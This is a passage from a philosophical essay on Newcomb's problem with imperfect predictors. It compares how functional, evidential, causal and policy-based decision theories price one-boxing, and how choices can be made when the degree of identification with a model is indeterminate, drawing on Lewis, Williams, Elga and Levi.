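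This is a good answer if you don't know some fact about the process. But if you knew every physical detail of it and still gave a credence of 50%, it would be hard to say what you were uncertain about. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact to be uncertain about.

### Two calculators with opposite signs

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, so the two run different algorithms. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers and leave negative numbers unmarked, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

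He thinks there are just two physical devices, and that which algorithms they run depends on how people interpret their displays. The same would be true of you and the predictor's simulation, even if the simulation were perfect. You should then take one box if the simulation is interpreted as having run your algorithm, and two if it isn't.

MacAskill adds that on most theories of computation, a physical process performs a computation if its states correspond to the computation's steps. This makes it too easy to find your algorithm, because there are many ways to match states to steps. Part of the American economy might happen to correspond to your decision procedure. If you then imagined your procedure returning two boxes, you would also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy is plainly irrelevant to your choice.

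A recent reply to the calculator example is that you can work out what one calculator displays from what the other displays, whatever the signs mean. Suppose twins run the same program, but in programming languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The first twin can prove that translating a program between these languages never changes what it does. If she assumes her own program will cooperate, she can deduce that her twin's will too. Similarly, a predictor's simulation might display "two" whenever you would take one box. If the predictor knows this and fills the box accordingly, the money will be there when you take one box, however anyone reads the display.

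This seems a convincing answer to the calculators, and it may also help with the economy. If you could match the economy to your algorithm only by first working out what you will decide, the match would not let you deduce anything new from your decision. But the reply depends on deduction, and you can't deduce a rough model's choice from your own. If the model agrees with people like you nine times in ten, you can infer only that it probably agreed with you this time, which is the same kind of inference you could make from a lesion.

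Drescher, who was sympathetic to these theories, had a similar worry about updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which you represent the world as a computer program. He compared two programs for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the first, the same variable stands for your decision procedure and the one the predictor examines. In the second, the predictor examines a constant that matches your actual procedure but stays the same when you imagine deciding differently. You should take one box if you represent the problem with the first program, but two if you use the second.

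Drescher was sure that the first program was correct, but he wanted a principle that explained why. Two computations can run on different hardware, use different steps and still give equivalent answers, so a theorist has a lot of latitude in deciding when to represent them by one variable. Without a principle, he thought, the theory might assume the answer it was supposed to provide. He had raised a similar concern about timeless decision theory, and thought it mattered more when the similarity was only approximate.

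Functional decision theorists sometimes reply that anyone who explains the mind in terms of computation also needs facts about which computations a brain performs. That is true of Neal and Aaronson, whose argument requires a simulation to be conscious because of how it works. If MacAskill is right about algorithms, there may be no fact about whether the simulation has any experiences, which would undermine their argument too.

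### Supposing that you are a different kind of agent

Imagining a different output raises another difficulty. If a function returns one box for certain inputs, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate taking two boxes, a functional decision theorist has to suppose that the function returns two boxes for those inputs, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call claims about what would follow from such a supposition counterpossibles. MacAskill says that when he imagines the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 has a different answer, he imagines one with no atoms and nothing of value in it.

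The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, points out that mathematicians often suppose impossible things, but only to derive contradictions. By their standards, if your function returned two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. They add that an agent needs to know only how the prediction would change, which is a more modest question, but they have no general method for answering it.

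Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't instead have you suppose that you are the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem. This supposition is possible whichever act you consider, since there could be agents who choose either one. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a predictor who had examined a two-boxer would probably have left the opaque box empty. Schwarz still thinks many of FDT's recommendations are badly wrong, but his suggestion would make them easier to understand.

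Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defends a similar idea by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". If your phone number ends in 7, it could have ended in 4, although the number 7 could not have been 4. Similarly, your decision algorithm could have returned two boxes, because you could have had a different algorithm, although no mathematical function could have had a different output. You need to suppose that a function has a different output only if you are certain that you would have used this very function whatever it returned. Kocurek thinks people are rarely that certain. Years of therapy or a series of brain scans might make someone so, and an artificial agent with access to its own source code might be already.

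For those agents, he proposes that supposing something impossible means reinterpreting the words that state it. He admits this is not yet a complete theory, since a great many reinterpretations are possible and agents consider only a few reasonable ones. He also doubts that any single ranking of impossible situations by similarity would work in every case.

Schwarz's supposition would help with imperfect models. Suppose a predictor scans your brain and builds a rough model from the scan. You would ask how often the model would have taken one box if the scan had been of someone disposed to take one, and how often if it had been of someone disposed to take two. These are causal questions, and the predictor's results with other people are evidence about the answers. You don't need to know how similar the model is to you or whether it runs your algorithm. The jump in MacAskill's first series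 might also disappear. S was there before you acquired your disposition, so an agent who looked only at S would have made the same prediction even if you had turned out differently in spite of S.

But the supposition covers fewer cases. Suppose your twin lives on the other side of the universe and came to reason as you do by coincidence. If you had been a different kind of agent, she would presumably have been just the same, so you would have no reason to cooperate with her. Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to apply even when two agents reason alike without a common cause. To get their answer, that you should cooperate, you would have to suppose that she would have been different too, and that again raises the question of when two people share an algorithm.

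You would also have to decide how long you have been this kind of agent. Drescher complained that a theory based on dispositions gives the wrong answer if the predictor examined the world before the agent was born. If supposing that you are this kind of agent changes only your adult character, a prediction made before your birth stays the same, and you should take both boxes. If it also changes whatever gave you that character, you should take one.

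### How much of the objection remains

Under FDT, the person outside the simulation chooses for their own benefit, so most of the objector's questions about identity don't matter, including whether the model is conscious, whether it is continuous with you, and how many simulations the predictor runs. If the model computes exactly what you compute, even in another notation, the price has a definite value. If it is only roughly like you, the objector's two possibilities return, and either the model suddenly stops counting as running your algorithm or it counts to a degree that nobody knows how to measure.

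This leaves less freedom than w did. In ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem, the functional price lies between zero, if none of the correlation reflects your algorithm, and the price under EDT, if all of it does. For a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the upper limit is $500,000. In the standard problem, where the transparent box holds $1,000, you should take one box if more than 0.2% of the correlation counts. If the transparent box held $400,000, more than 80% would have to count, and functional decision theorists who agreed on all the physical facts might still disagree about whether it does.

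They might also disagree about which facts about you belong to your algorithm. Levinstein and Soares discuss a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, but you don't want to die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares prefer to treat psychopathy as a matter of how you would act, so your algorithm's output settles whether you are a psychopath, and you shouldn't press. But they allow that psychopathy might instead influence people's behaviour by bypassing their reasoning. Then imagining a different output doesn't change whether you are a psychopath, and whether you should press depends on how likely you were to be one in the first place.

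Functional decision theorists could avoid these disputes by counting every correlation between your choice and the prediction, whatever produces it. But they would then be evidential decision theorists, and would have to recommend against smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

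## The view that only the predictor's accuracy matters

Under evidential decision theory, you can choose whether to take one box or both without deciding who counts as you. You need only the probability that the opaque box is full if you take one box, and the probability that it is full if you take both. Given those probabilities, it makes no difference whether the predictor's model has experiences, cares about you or runs your algorithm. A detailed simulation and a line in a file are treated the same if they are equally good evidence about your choice. The calculation doesn't use the identification weight w, so you only have to work out how accurate the predictor is.

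### Replicas and their reliability

Lewis treated imperfect models this way in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), thirty years before the forum exchange. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two people can take $1,000 from a transparent box, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves their $1,000 behind. Neither can affect what the other does.

Lewis then removes everything he thinks inessential from Newcomb's problem. The prediction doesn't have to come before your choice, but your choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, as long as your million depends on some process from which a person could have predicted what you would do. His main example is putting a replica of you in a replica of your situation and seeing whether it takes the $1,000. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model or a pattern of beads on an abacus.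 It could also be another person in the same position, such as your fellow prisoner, so Lewis concludes that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis doesn't need to measure how much your fellow prisoner is like you, which is probably not much. He averages how confident you would be that you and the replica choose alike if you took the $1,000 and how confident you would be if you left it. EDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if this average is more than (1 + r)/2, where r is the value to you of the $1,000 divided by that of the $1,000,000. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is the usual 0.5005, and it rises to 0.7 if the transparent box holds $400,000 instead. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to you as the thousand, the threshold is 0.505.

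Philosophers still disagree about whether the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem are the same problem. Badici (*Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, 2023) discusses the objection that Lewis overlooked differences in what the agents know. Céspedes (*There are replicas and replicas*, 2013) defends Lewis against one of his critics. The threshold is correct either way because it follows from your probabilities and the payoffs.

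Lewis himself would take the $1,000 however reliable the replica was. He uses reliability to work out when EDT and CDT disagree, not to decide which is right. Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a double in the other half of the universe who can't fail to do whatever he does. If Leslie wants a bird there dead, he only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for guaranteeing that things get done. But only an exact double provides that guarantee, since a rough one would merely be likely to throw a stone when Leslie did.

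### Twins who know which of them they are

One philosopher who favours one-boxing argues that uncertainty about who you are can't rescue CDT. The philosopher's main example has the same payoffs as Lewis's Prisoner's Dilemma, but the players are deterministic twin programs with identical inputs, and each cares only about its own money. The twins must choose alike, yet CDT recommends that both take the $1,000, which the philosopher finds crazy.

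The simulation argument doesn't change CDT's recommendation to take the $1,000. Whichever twin you are, leaving the money behind costs you $1,000 and doesn't affect what else you receive, so the odds you assign to being either twin make no difference.

The critic then gives the twins hats of different colours, or different goals, so that you know which one you are. The critic thinks you should still cooperate if your choices are closely enough correlated and cooperation pays well enough. Cooper and colleagues could defend CDT by giving you some credence that you are the other twin, as they did for twins with different shoes. But that helps only if you would, as the other twin, care about the money the first twin gets, and the critic's twins don't care about each other's money.

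The critic says much the same about less exact twins. If the copying process makes small errors, or there is some randomness in the rooms, the correlation will probably survive, and you should take account of whatever remains. The critic admits that the argument becomes less compelling. With an exact copy, you could rehearse the problem with play money, choose on any whim, and find that your copy had followed the same whim. With a copy whose psychology was slightly different, your whims would soon diverge. The critic answers that only the correlation in the real case matters, and that two people who choose differently with play money might still reason alike about a million dollars.

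This is a reasonable answer, but it means that a predictor's accuracy depends partly on how you decide. Suppose a predictor is right 95% of the time about people who compare expected payoffs, and 50% of the time about people who, like Aaronson's narrator, count the letters in remembered words. The price is then $900,000 for people who compare payoffs and $0 for people who count letters.

### Choosing a policy in advance

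You can also do without identification by following the ex ante optimal policy, which depends only on the payoffs and the probability of each prediction given each policy. This approach agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, but the two can disagree when you learn something before you choose.

Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which introduced updateless decision theory, applies this approach to counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, the payment on heads is $100 and the possible reward on tails is $10,000. An evidential decision theorist who has seen heads refuses, because paying is no longer evidence of getting the $10,000. Dai's agent, even after seeing heads, considers what would happen in both cases if its program paid. To do this, it has to work out how accurate Omega is, but not whether it is itself Omega's simulation. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability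 that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

In Dai's theory, the agent relies on a "mathematical intuition" to judge what follows from its program's output, but Dai calls the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. If the predictor uses a rough model, the agent must judge how far the model's output depends on the agent's output, which is the same question functional decision theorists couldn't answer. Cooper and colleagues avoid the question by treating the agent's policy as ordinary evidence about the prediction.

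EDT and the policy view can disagree even when the predictor is perfect, as in a case from Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose there is a 1% chance that you have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether you have them sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you would pay on receiving the letter. Once the letter arrives, you can be sure that you have no termites if you pay and that you do if you refuse, so EDT recommends paying.

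But a policy of paying leaves the chance of termites at 1% and brings you the letter in the 99% of cases where you have no termites, so it costs you $990 on average. A policy of refusing costs nothing. Both calculations use the same perfect predictor, so its accuracy alone doesn't settle whether to pay. You also have to decide whether to judge your choice from before the letter came or after.

### Unequal accuracies

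A predictor may be better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers. Let q1 be the probability that the prediction is right if you take one box, and q2 the probability that it is right if you take both. You can expect q1 × M from one box and (1 − q2) × M + K from two, so

price = (q1 + q2 − 1) × M.

If q1 is 0.95 and q2 is 0.6, for example, the price is $550,000.

| q1 | q2 | Expected from one box | Expected in the opaque box if you take both | Price |
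|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | $950,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | $600,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| 0.775 | 0.775 | $775,000 | $225,000 | $550,000 |
| 0 | 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The price depends only on the average of the two accuracies, which is Lewis's measure. The last row describes a predictor who always expects people to take both boxes. If 95% of people do, this predictor is right 95% of the time, but taking one box is no evidence that the opaque box is full.

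You therefore can't calculate the price from a predictor's overall record unless you know how many of the people in it took one box and how many took two. The predictor in the first row would be right 91.5% of the time if nine people in ten took one box, and 63.5% of the time if only one in ten did. Putting those figures into the formula for equal accuracies gives prices of $830,000 and $270,000, but the correct price is $550,000 in both cases.

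The philosopher Howard Sobel's version of the problem avoids this difficulty. Barnett's philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, uses it to introduce Newcomb's problem. In Sobel's version, a psychologist has tested 100 people who took the $1,000 and 100 who refused it, and has made one wrong prediction. The psychologist's accuracy is therefore 99% for one group and 100% for the other. The price is $990,000 whichever group the mistake was in.

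### Whose record applies to you

Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time about people in general and 60% of the time about people who have studied Newcomb's problem, and is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers in each group. You have studied the problem. Based on the general record, you should take one box if the transparent box holds less than $800,000. Based on the record for people who have studied the problem, that limit falls to $200,000. The transparent box holds $1,000 in the standard problem, so you should take one box whichever record you use. If it held $400,000, you would have to know which record to use.

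This is an example of the reference class problem: the probability of an event may change with how you classify it. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek notes that people usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. He argues that other interpretations have versions of it too, including subjectivism, the view that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief.

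In this example, it seems clear that you should use the record for people who have studied the problem, because it uses more of what you know. But you may also know that you are cautious and have read Lewis and found him unconvincing. If the predictor has met only ten such people and was right about seven, the price is $400,000, and one different result would have changed it by $200,000. If you include everything you know about yourself, the class will probably contain nobody else, so there will be no record to use.

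A narrow class can also contain too little variety. If everyone who reasons exactly as you do takes one box, you may be able to estimate q1 from their results, but to estimate q2 you need people who differ from you in whatever makes them take both boxes. One defender of EDT makes a similar point about the smoking lesion. If everyone followed EDT and nobody knew whether they had the lesion, nobody would smoke, so smoking wouldn't correlate with the lesion. The correlation must come from people who decide differently or who know more, so it may not hold for you.

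You might instead estimate accuracy from what the predictor knows. According to *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020), you should prefer one box if your priors lead you to expect that the predictor's additional data will make it nearly omniscient, and two if you expect the data to leave it too uncertain about your decision. You can then choose even if the predictor has no record, but two people with different priors may still calculate different prices.

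The policy view has a version of this problem too, because to calculate an ex ante payoff you have to decide how much of what you now know to set aside. The 90% record might have applied to you before you studied Newcomb's problem, but it no longer does. The critic who described the selfish twins favours something like the policy view but is unsure how anyone could pick the right standpoint, which might even be one that nobody has ever occupied.

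### When you know your own inclinations

Evidential decision theorists have a standard reply to the smoking lesion, called the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". Once you notice the craving, you already have evidence that you have the lesion, and smoking gives you no further evidence, so you may as well smoke. Neal's philosophy student was in the same position once she knew what the oracle had asked her.

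The same defence may lead an evidential decision theorist to take both boxes. Suppose half of all people are inclined to take one box and half to take two, and 90% of each group act as inclined. A predictor detects people's inclinations perfectly and fills the box for everyone inclined to take one. It is right 90% of the time, so if you know nothing about your own inclination, taking both boxes means expecting $800,000 less in the box. That difference shrinks as you become surer that you are inclined to take one box.

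| Your credence that you are inclined to take one box | Price under EDT |
|---|---|
| 50% | $800,000 |
| 90% | $487,805 |
| 99% | $82,212 |
| 99.9% | $8,817 |
| 100% | $0 |

With $1,000 in the transparent box, EDT recommends taking both boxes only if you are about 99.99% sure of your inclination, and few people know themselves that well. With $400,000 in the box, a credence of 99% is more than enough.

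In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger defends the idea behind this reply. Others have used models of deliberation, in which an agent's beliefs change as they think, to argue that introspection doesn't remove the correlation. Huttegger argues that introspection does remove it when rational deliberation is adequately understood, though he calls his proposal modest. If the tickle defence works in general, EDT agrees with CDT, so EDT no longer gives you a reason to take one box.

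Whether the tickle defense works in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor can foresee. A predictor who simulates your whole deliberation will foresee that you notice your inclination and what you then do about it. Suppose it predicts correctly for 90% of the people who follow an inclination to take one box and for 90% of those who resist it. Your choice is then still evidence of what it predicted, and taking both boxes lowers the expected amount in the opaque box by $800,000. So even under EDT you need to know something about how the predictor works, though not whether its model is you.

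Certainty about your own decision causes a related difficulty. Suppose the predictor foresees every deliberate choice but never a slip of the hand. If you are sure you have decided on one box, you could take both only by a slip, and the opaque box would still be full. For you, q1 is 1 and q2 is 0, so the price is $0 and EDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. But taking both for that reason would be a deliberate choice, and the predictor would have left the opaque box empty, so q2 changes while you are still deciding.

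### Correlation without influence

Causal decision theorists object to all these calculations because a correlation isn't a reason to act unless your act influences the outcome. For example, HIV patients who receive a certain treatment die more often than other patients because doctors give it to people who are already very sick. Withholding the treatment because of that correlation would be terrible. Evidential decision theorists would answer that a doctor should compare patients who are equally sick, since she knows how sick her patient is. Causal decision theorists can reply that the doctor has to correct for sickness because she wants to know what the treatment does.

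In Newcomb's problem, the causalist reply seems most natural when the predictor is long dead and only fairly accurate. Suppose your great-grandfather, whose predictions were right 80% of the time, left the two boxes in the attic for you. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, even if that means leaving as much as $600,000 in the other. But it is hard to see why you should leave even $1,000, since he either filled the opaque box or left it empty before you were born.

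Lewis later accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news, meaning that it tells people to act to get good news rather than to bring about good results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because functional decision theorists and others also take one box. The termite letter looks like better evidence, because paying would get you reassuring news about your house without making termites any less likely.

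The causalist position also has a drawback. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that causalists have to say that rational people sometimes choose an act when a more desirable one is available, where an act's desirability is its expected utility as EDT calculates it. Lewis would still take both boxes because he would get his million or not regardless of what he did.

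That reason is less secure if the replica is an atom-for-atom duplicate in an indistinguishable situation, because Lewis might then be the replica, a possibility he doesn't discuss. His reason still holds for a fellow prisoner or an old man's notes about his family, because nobody could mistake themselves for either.

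## Whether an unfixed degree of identification leaves the choice function undefined

A causal reasoner who might be the model needs the identification weight w, though an evidential decision theorist never does. The objector said that if nothing fixes w, the price of one-boxing has multiple values and so isn't a function. That could mean that the theory gives no answer, that it gives several answers at once, that it is a family of theories with one for each w, or that it is a single theory with an unknown input. Some of these complaints are much more damaging than others.

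### When a theory gives no answer

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a real gap of this kind. To evaluate taking both boxes, you need the probability that the opaque box is full given that you take both, which is the probability that you take both and the box is full, divided by the probability that you take both. If you are certain that you will take one box, both of those probabilities are zero, and the ratio is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that an agent in a deterministic world would face this problem if it had an accurate enough description of that world, because it would assign probability zero to every act except the one it was going to take.

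Making the agent slightly unsure what it will do fills the gap, but Soares and Fallenstein think this is only a partial remedy. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and will choose well only if cosmic rays hit it. If it supposes that it chooses well, it has to conclude that cosmic rays have damaged it and that it should pay a large sum for a reset. The good act may then look worse than the bad one, so the theory can give wrong advice even though every probability is defined.

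The price formula is undefined only when you are certain that you are the model, because the odds c/(1 − c) then involve dividing by zero. The choice is still clear, because the formula came from comparing c × L × e × M with the expected cost, (1 − c) × S, which is now zero. You should therefore take one box however large the sure sum S is, provided that you care at all about the person outside and your choice has some influence.

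In every other case, w and e determine the price. You can't calculate the price without w, but that is no more a fault in the formula than needing a rectangle's width is a fault in the formula for area.

Causal decision theory (CDT) also needs an input it doesn't provide. Soares and Fallenstein call it underspecified because applying it formally requires representing the agent's act as a single node in a causal graph. A detailed description of the agent would mention only transistors or neurons, and if the agent ran on several machines, it would be hard to say which of them made up the act. People usually agree on what counts as the act, as they do on which body is yours, but the defender and the objector disagree on w.

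### One choice function for each weight

Once you fix w, each option has a value in dollars, which is the amount it gets you if you are the person outside plus w times the amount it puts in the opaque box if you are the model. With an influence of 1, taking only the opaque box is worth w × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth K. Because each option has a single value, you can rank any number of options without cycles.

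This gives you a choice function, a rule that returns one option from each set of options, except when two options tie for best. Expected utility theory has the same exception, so strictly it gives a choice correspondence, a rule that returns a set of permissible options. A causal reasoner can also face several ratifiable policies in one problem. But a correspondence is still a function, because its output is always a single set. Returning several permissible options therefore doesn't make a theory undefined, though a theory that always did so would give little guidance.

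The defender has a family of choice functions, one for each degree of identification w. This is familiar from expected utility theory, which also gives different advice for different probabilities and utilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities, but his thesis allows two people with the same evidence to have different ones. Similarly, someone with a w of 0.2 and someone with a w of 0.7 each know what to do. The objection must therefore be about how you choose w.

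### When the weight has a true value that you don't know

You might think that w has a correct value but be unsure what it is. Suppose there is an even chance that you are the model, and you think the right level of concern for the person outside is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.5, so with an influence of 1 the theory gives a single price, $500,000.

If you are unsure what your credence that you are the model should be, the correct price comes from averaging the possible credences, not their odds, because the expected gain from taking one box rises linearly with your credence. Suppose your concern is full, and you think the right credence is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average credence is 0.5, which gives even odds and a price of $1,000,000. The corresponding odds are 0.25 and 4, and averaging those instead would give 2.125 and a price of $2,125,000.

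Averaging works if you are unsure about something, such as whether the model is conscious, but it doesn't help if the objector is right that neither facts nor preferences settle w, because there would be no correct value to be unsure about.

### When it is indeterminate whether someone is you

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how people should choose when the facts run out in this way. He borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which a man called Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet. Somebody later comes out, and it is indeterminate whether that person is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. Before he goes in, a broker offers to take perhaps $100 from him and pay thousands to whoever comes out. If Alpha refuses, he can spend the money on a last party. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

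| | Alpha is the person who comes out | Alpha is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha invests | 100 | −100 |
| Alpha refuses | 10 | −90 |

Alpha already knows everything the machine will do to him, so there is no unknown outcome to which he could assign a probability of survival. If the Cabinet instead gave him a 50% chance of surviving, he could calculate that investing was worth 0 on average and refusing was worth −40, so he should invest.

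Williams assumes that identity is what matters to Alpha. If Alpha refused to invest no matter how large the payment, he would be treating the person who comes out as someone else, and so treating indeterminate survival as death. If he invested no matter how small the payment, he would be treating that person as himself. Williams thinks two patterns remain. Alpha might invest only when the payment passes some threshold, or he might sometimes invest and sometimes refuse the same offer.

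A smooth rule for w gives a threshold, but whether the rule suits an indeterminate case depends on what indeterminacy is. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, compares four theories of indeterminacy, all of which start from the acceptable ways of making a vague claim precise, or "sharpenings". One of his examples is how far a desire for an apple should extend to a "pepple", a fruit halfway between a pear and an apple.

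We can ask the same question about a model. Suppose the odds are even, the influence is 1, and as the model you would care about the person outside only if you were that person. Suppose also that you and the person outside are the same person on 70% of the sharpenings.

| Theory of indeterminacy | How far pepples count when you want an apple | Price for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A claim is true only if it is true on every sharpening | Not at all | $0 |
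| A claim is true if it is true on at least one sharpening | Fully | $1,000,000 |
| A claim is as true as the share of sharpenings on which it is true | In proportion to that share | $700,000 |
| One sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which | It is indeterminate whether they count | Indeterminate between $0 and $1,000,000 |

So even if there is no fact about whether the model is you, the price may still have one value, as it does on three of these theories. The theory with degrees of truth is the natural choice for the defender. Williams discusses it in connection with Lewis, who argued against Parfit that caring about identity and caring about psychological connectedness can amount to the same thing, because identity can be indeterminate.

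The objector can still ask where the 70% comes from. Williams assumes some way to measure the sharpenings but leaves open how to choose it. Someone who measured them differently would calculate a different price, and the defender would again have many smooth rules and no reason to prefer any of them.

### Rules for a range of weights

Suppose the defender says that every weight w from 0.1 to 0.9 is admissible, meaning that neither facts nor preferences rule it out. With an influence of 1, the price could then be anything from $100,000 to $900,000. Whether the defender can still tell you what to do depends on the rule for using the range.

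Isaac Levi's condition of E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best for at least one admissible weight. Williams adopts a rule that permits all and only the options that meet this condition. He calls it Caprice, a name he takes from Weatherson. You could instead permit an option only if it is best for every admissible weight, commit to one weight, or choose the option with the best worst case. Levi uses a rule roughly like the last one to choose among options that pass his condition.

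| Rule | $1,000 in the transparent box | $500,000 | $950,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit whatever is best for some weight | One box | Either | Two boxes |
| Permit only what is best for every weight | One box | Neither | Two boxes |
| Commit to one weight, such as 0.6 | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Choose the best worst case | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |

In the standard problem the rules agree, because every weight in the range favours taking one box. At $500,000, the rule requiring agreement permits neither option, although you must choose one. A theory with that rule would be undefined, as the objector feared. Caprice always permits at least one option when the number of options is finite, because at least one must be best for any weight you pick.

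Committing to one weight also avoids the problem, but it is hard to justify. Elga considers a rule of betting according to the midpoint of one's range of probabilities. He objects that if the evidence is too thin to support a precise probability, it would be strange for it to support a precise price. Similarly, a defender who admits that nothing singles out one weight would have trouble explaining why the price should be exactly $500,000.

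Caprice also treats compromises differently than averaging does. Suppose the transparent box holds $500,000 and the predictor adds the option of taking just $300,000 from it. If the model took that option, the predictor will have put $500,000 in the opaque box.

| Option | Value if w = 0.1 | Value if w = 0.5 | Value if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $100,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
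| Take everything in both boxes | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Compromise | $350,000 | $550,000 | $750,000 |

The compromise is best for weights between 0.4 and 0.6, so Caprice permits it if the whole range is admissible. If only 0.1 and 0.9 are admissible, Caprice forbids it, because it isn't best for either. But someone who thought the correct weight was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 would average them to 0.5 and choose the compromise.

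Williams accepts this difference between indeterminacy and ordinary uncertainty. He imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors could give no treatment, which is best if the patient is dead, or an excellent and expensive treatment, which is best if the patient is alive. A cheap, mediocre treatment isn't best either way, so on his view doctors shouldn't choose it, though it could be a sensible hedge if they didn't know whether the patient was alive.

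When Caprice permits several acts, Williams suggests choosing among them at random, with chances that match the share of sharpenings favouring each. If the weights are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and the transparent box holds $300,000, three-quarters of the weights favour one box, so you would take one box with 75% probability. This has a strange result in Newcomb's problem, because even a perfect copy of you will match your choice only 62.5% of the time if it also chooses at random, independently of you.

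### Turning down a certain gain

Elga thinks permissive rules like these allow people to act irrationally. He describes two bets on some claim. With Bet A, you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false. With Bet B, you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But suppose your probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A is bad for probabilities above 60% and Bet B is bad for probabilities below 40%, so a permissive rule lets you turn down each bet, and therefore both, even if you knew from the start that both were coming. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who cared only about money would do that.

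The same thing can happen with w. Suppose some benefit, such as a dollar for someone who is only roughly like you, is worth w dollars to you. A dealer offers to provide the benefit for 50 cents. Whether or not you buy it, the dealer then offers you 60 cents to give up a benefit of the same size. Buying gains you w dollars minus 50 cents, and selling gains you 60 cents minus w dollars.

| Weight w | Gain from buying | Gain from selling | Gain from doing both |
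|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −$0.40 | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| 0.55 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| 0.9 | $0.40 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |

If every weight from 0.1 to 0.9 is admissible, Caprice lets you refuse to buy, because buying is a mistake at 0.1. It also lets you refuse to sell, because selling is a mistake at 0.9. If you refuse both, you miss a guaranteed gain of 10 cents, or $100,000 if the amounts are a million times larger.

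Nobody with a fixed weight would refuse both offers, since they would refuse to buy only if w were 0.5 or less and refuse to sell only if it were 0.6 or more. But Caprice is still well defined, because it permits at least one response to each offer. If Elga's argument works, it shows that Caprice is a bad rule, not that it is undefined.

### Whether refusing both trades is irrational

Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. According to Elga, Levi thinks that people need not rely on the same probability in both decisions, and that requiring them to would make their judgements too rigid over time. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

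Most people would probably rather avoid the loss, and an obvious way is to consider both trades together. You know both are coming, so you can choose among four plans. Accepting both trades always gains you 10 cents more than refusing both, so Caprice forbids refusing both if you apply it to whole plans.

The best-worst-case rule's verdicts change even more. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend a rule of this kind, maximising minimum expected utility, against Elga. Applied to each trade separately, the rule requires you to refuse both, since buying might lose you 40 cents and selling might lose you 30. Applied to plans, it requires you to accept both, because that is the only plan with a guaranteed gain.

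Elga objects to rules that judge a series of acts as a whole. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money, considering Bet B in two situations. In one she has already turned down Bet A, and in the other she has never heard of it. Turning down Bet B has exactly the same consequences for her in both, so he thinks it can't be irrational in one and acceptable in the other. Even if Sally planned to accept Bet B when she turned down Bet A, Elga sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for a rule against breaking mirrors, as long as she doesn't mind breaking plans.

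You could agree with Elga about Sally and still think she may refuse both bets. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss criticises Williams's theory, proposes alternatives, and defends the view that no norm of rationality is essentially about how a person's states or acts at different times fit together. On a view like hers, your earlier refusal to buy can't by itself make it irrational to refuse to sell now.

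In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) argues that treating imprecise credences as a case of vagueness avoids Elga's conclusion.

### Making up your mind by choosing

You could also let each choice narrow the range of weights. If you refuse to buy for 50 cents, you discard every weight above 0.5. Selling for 60 cents is then best under every remaining weight, so you sell.

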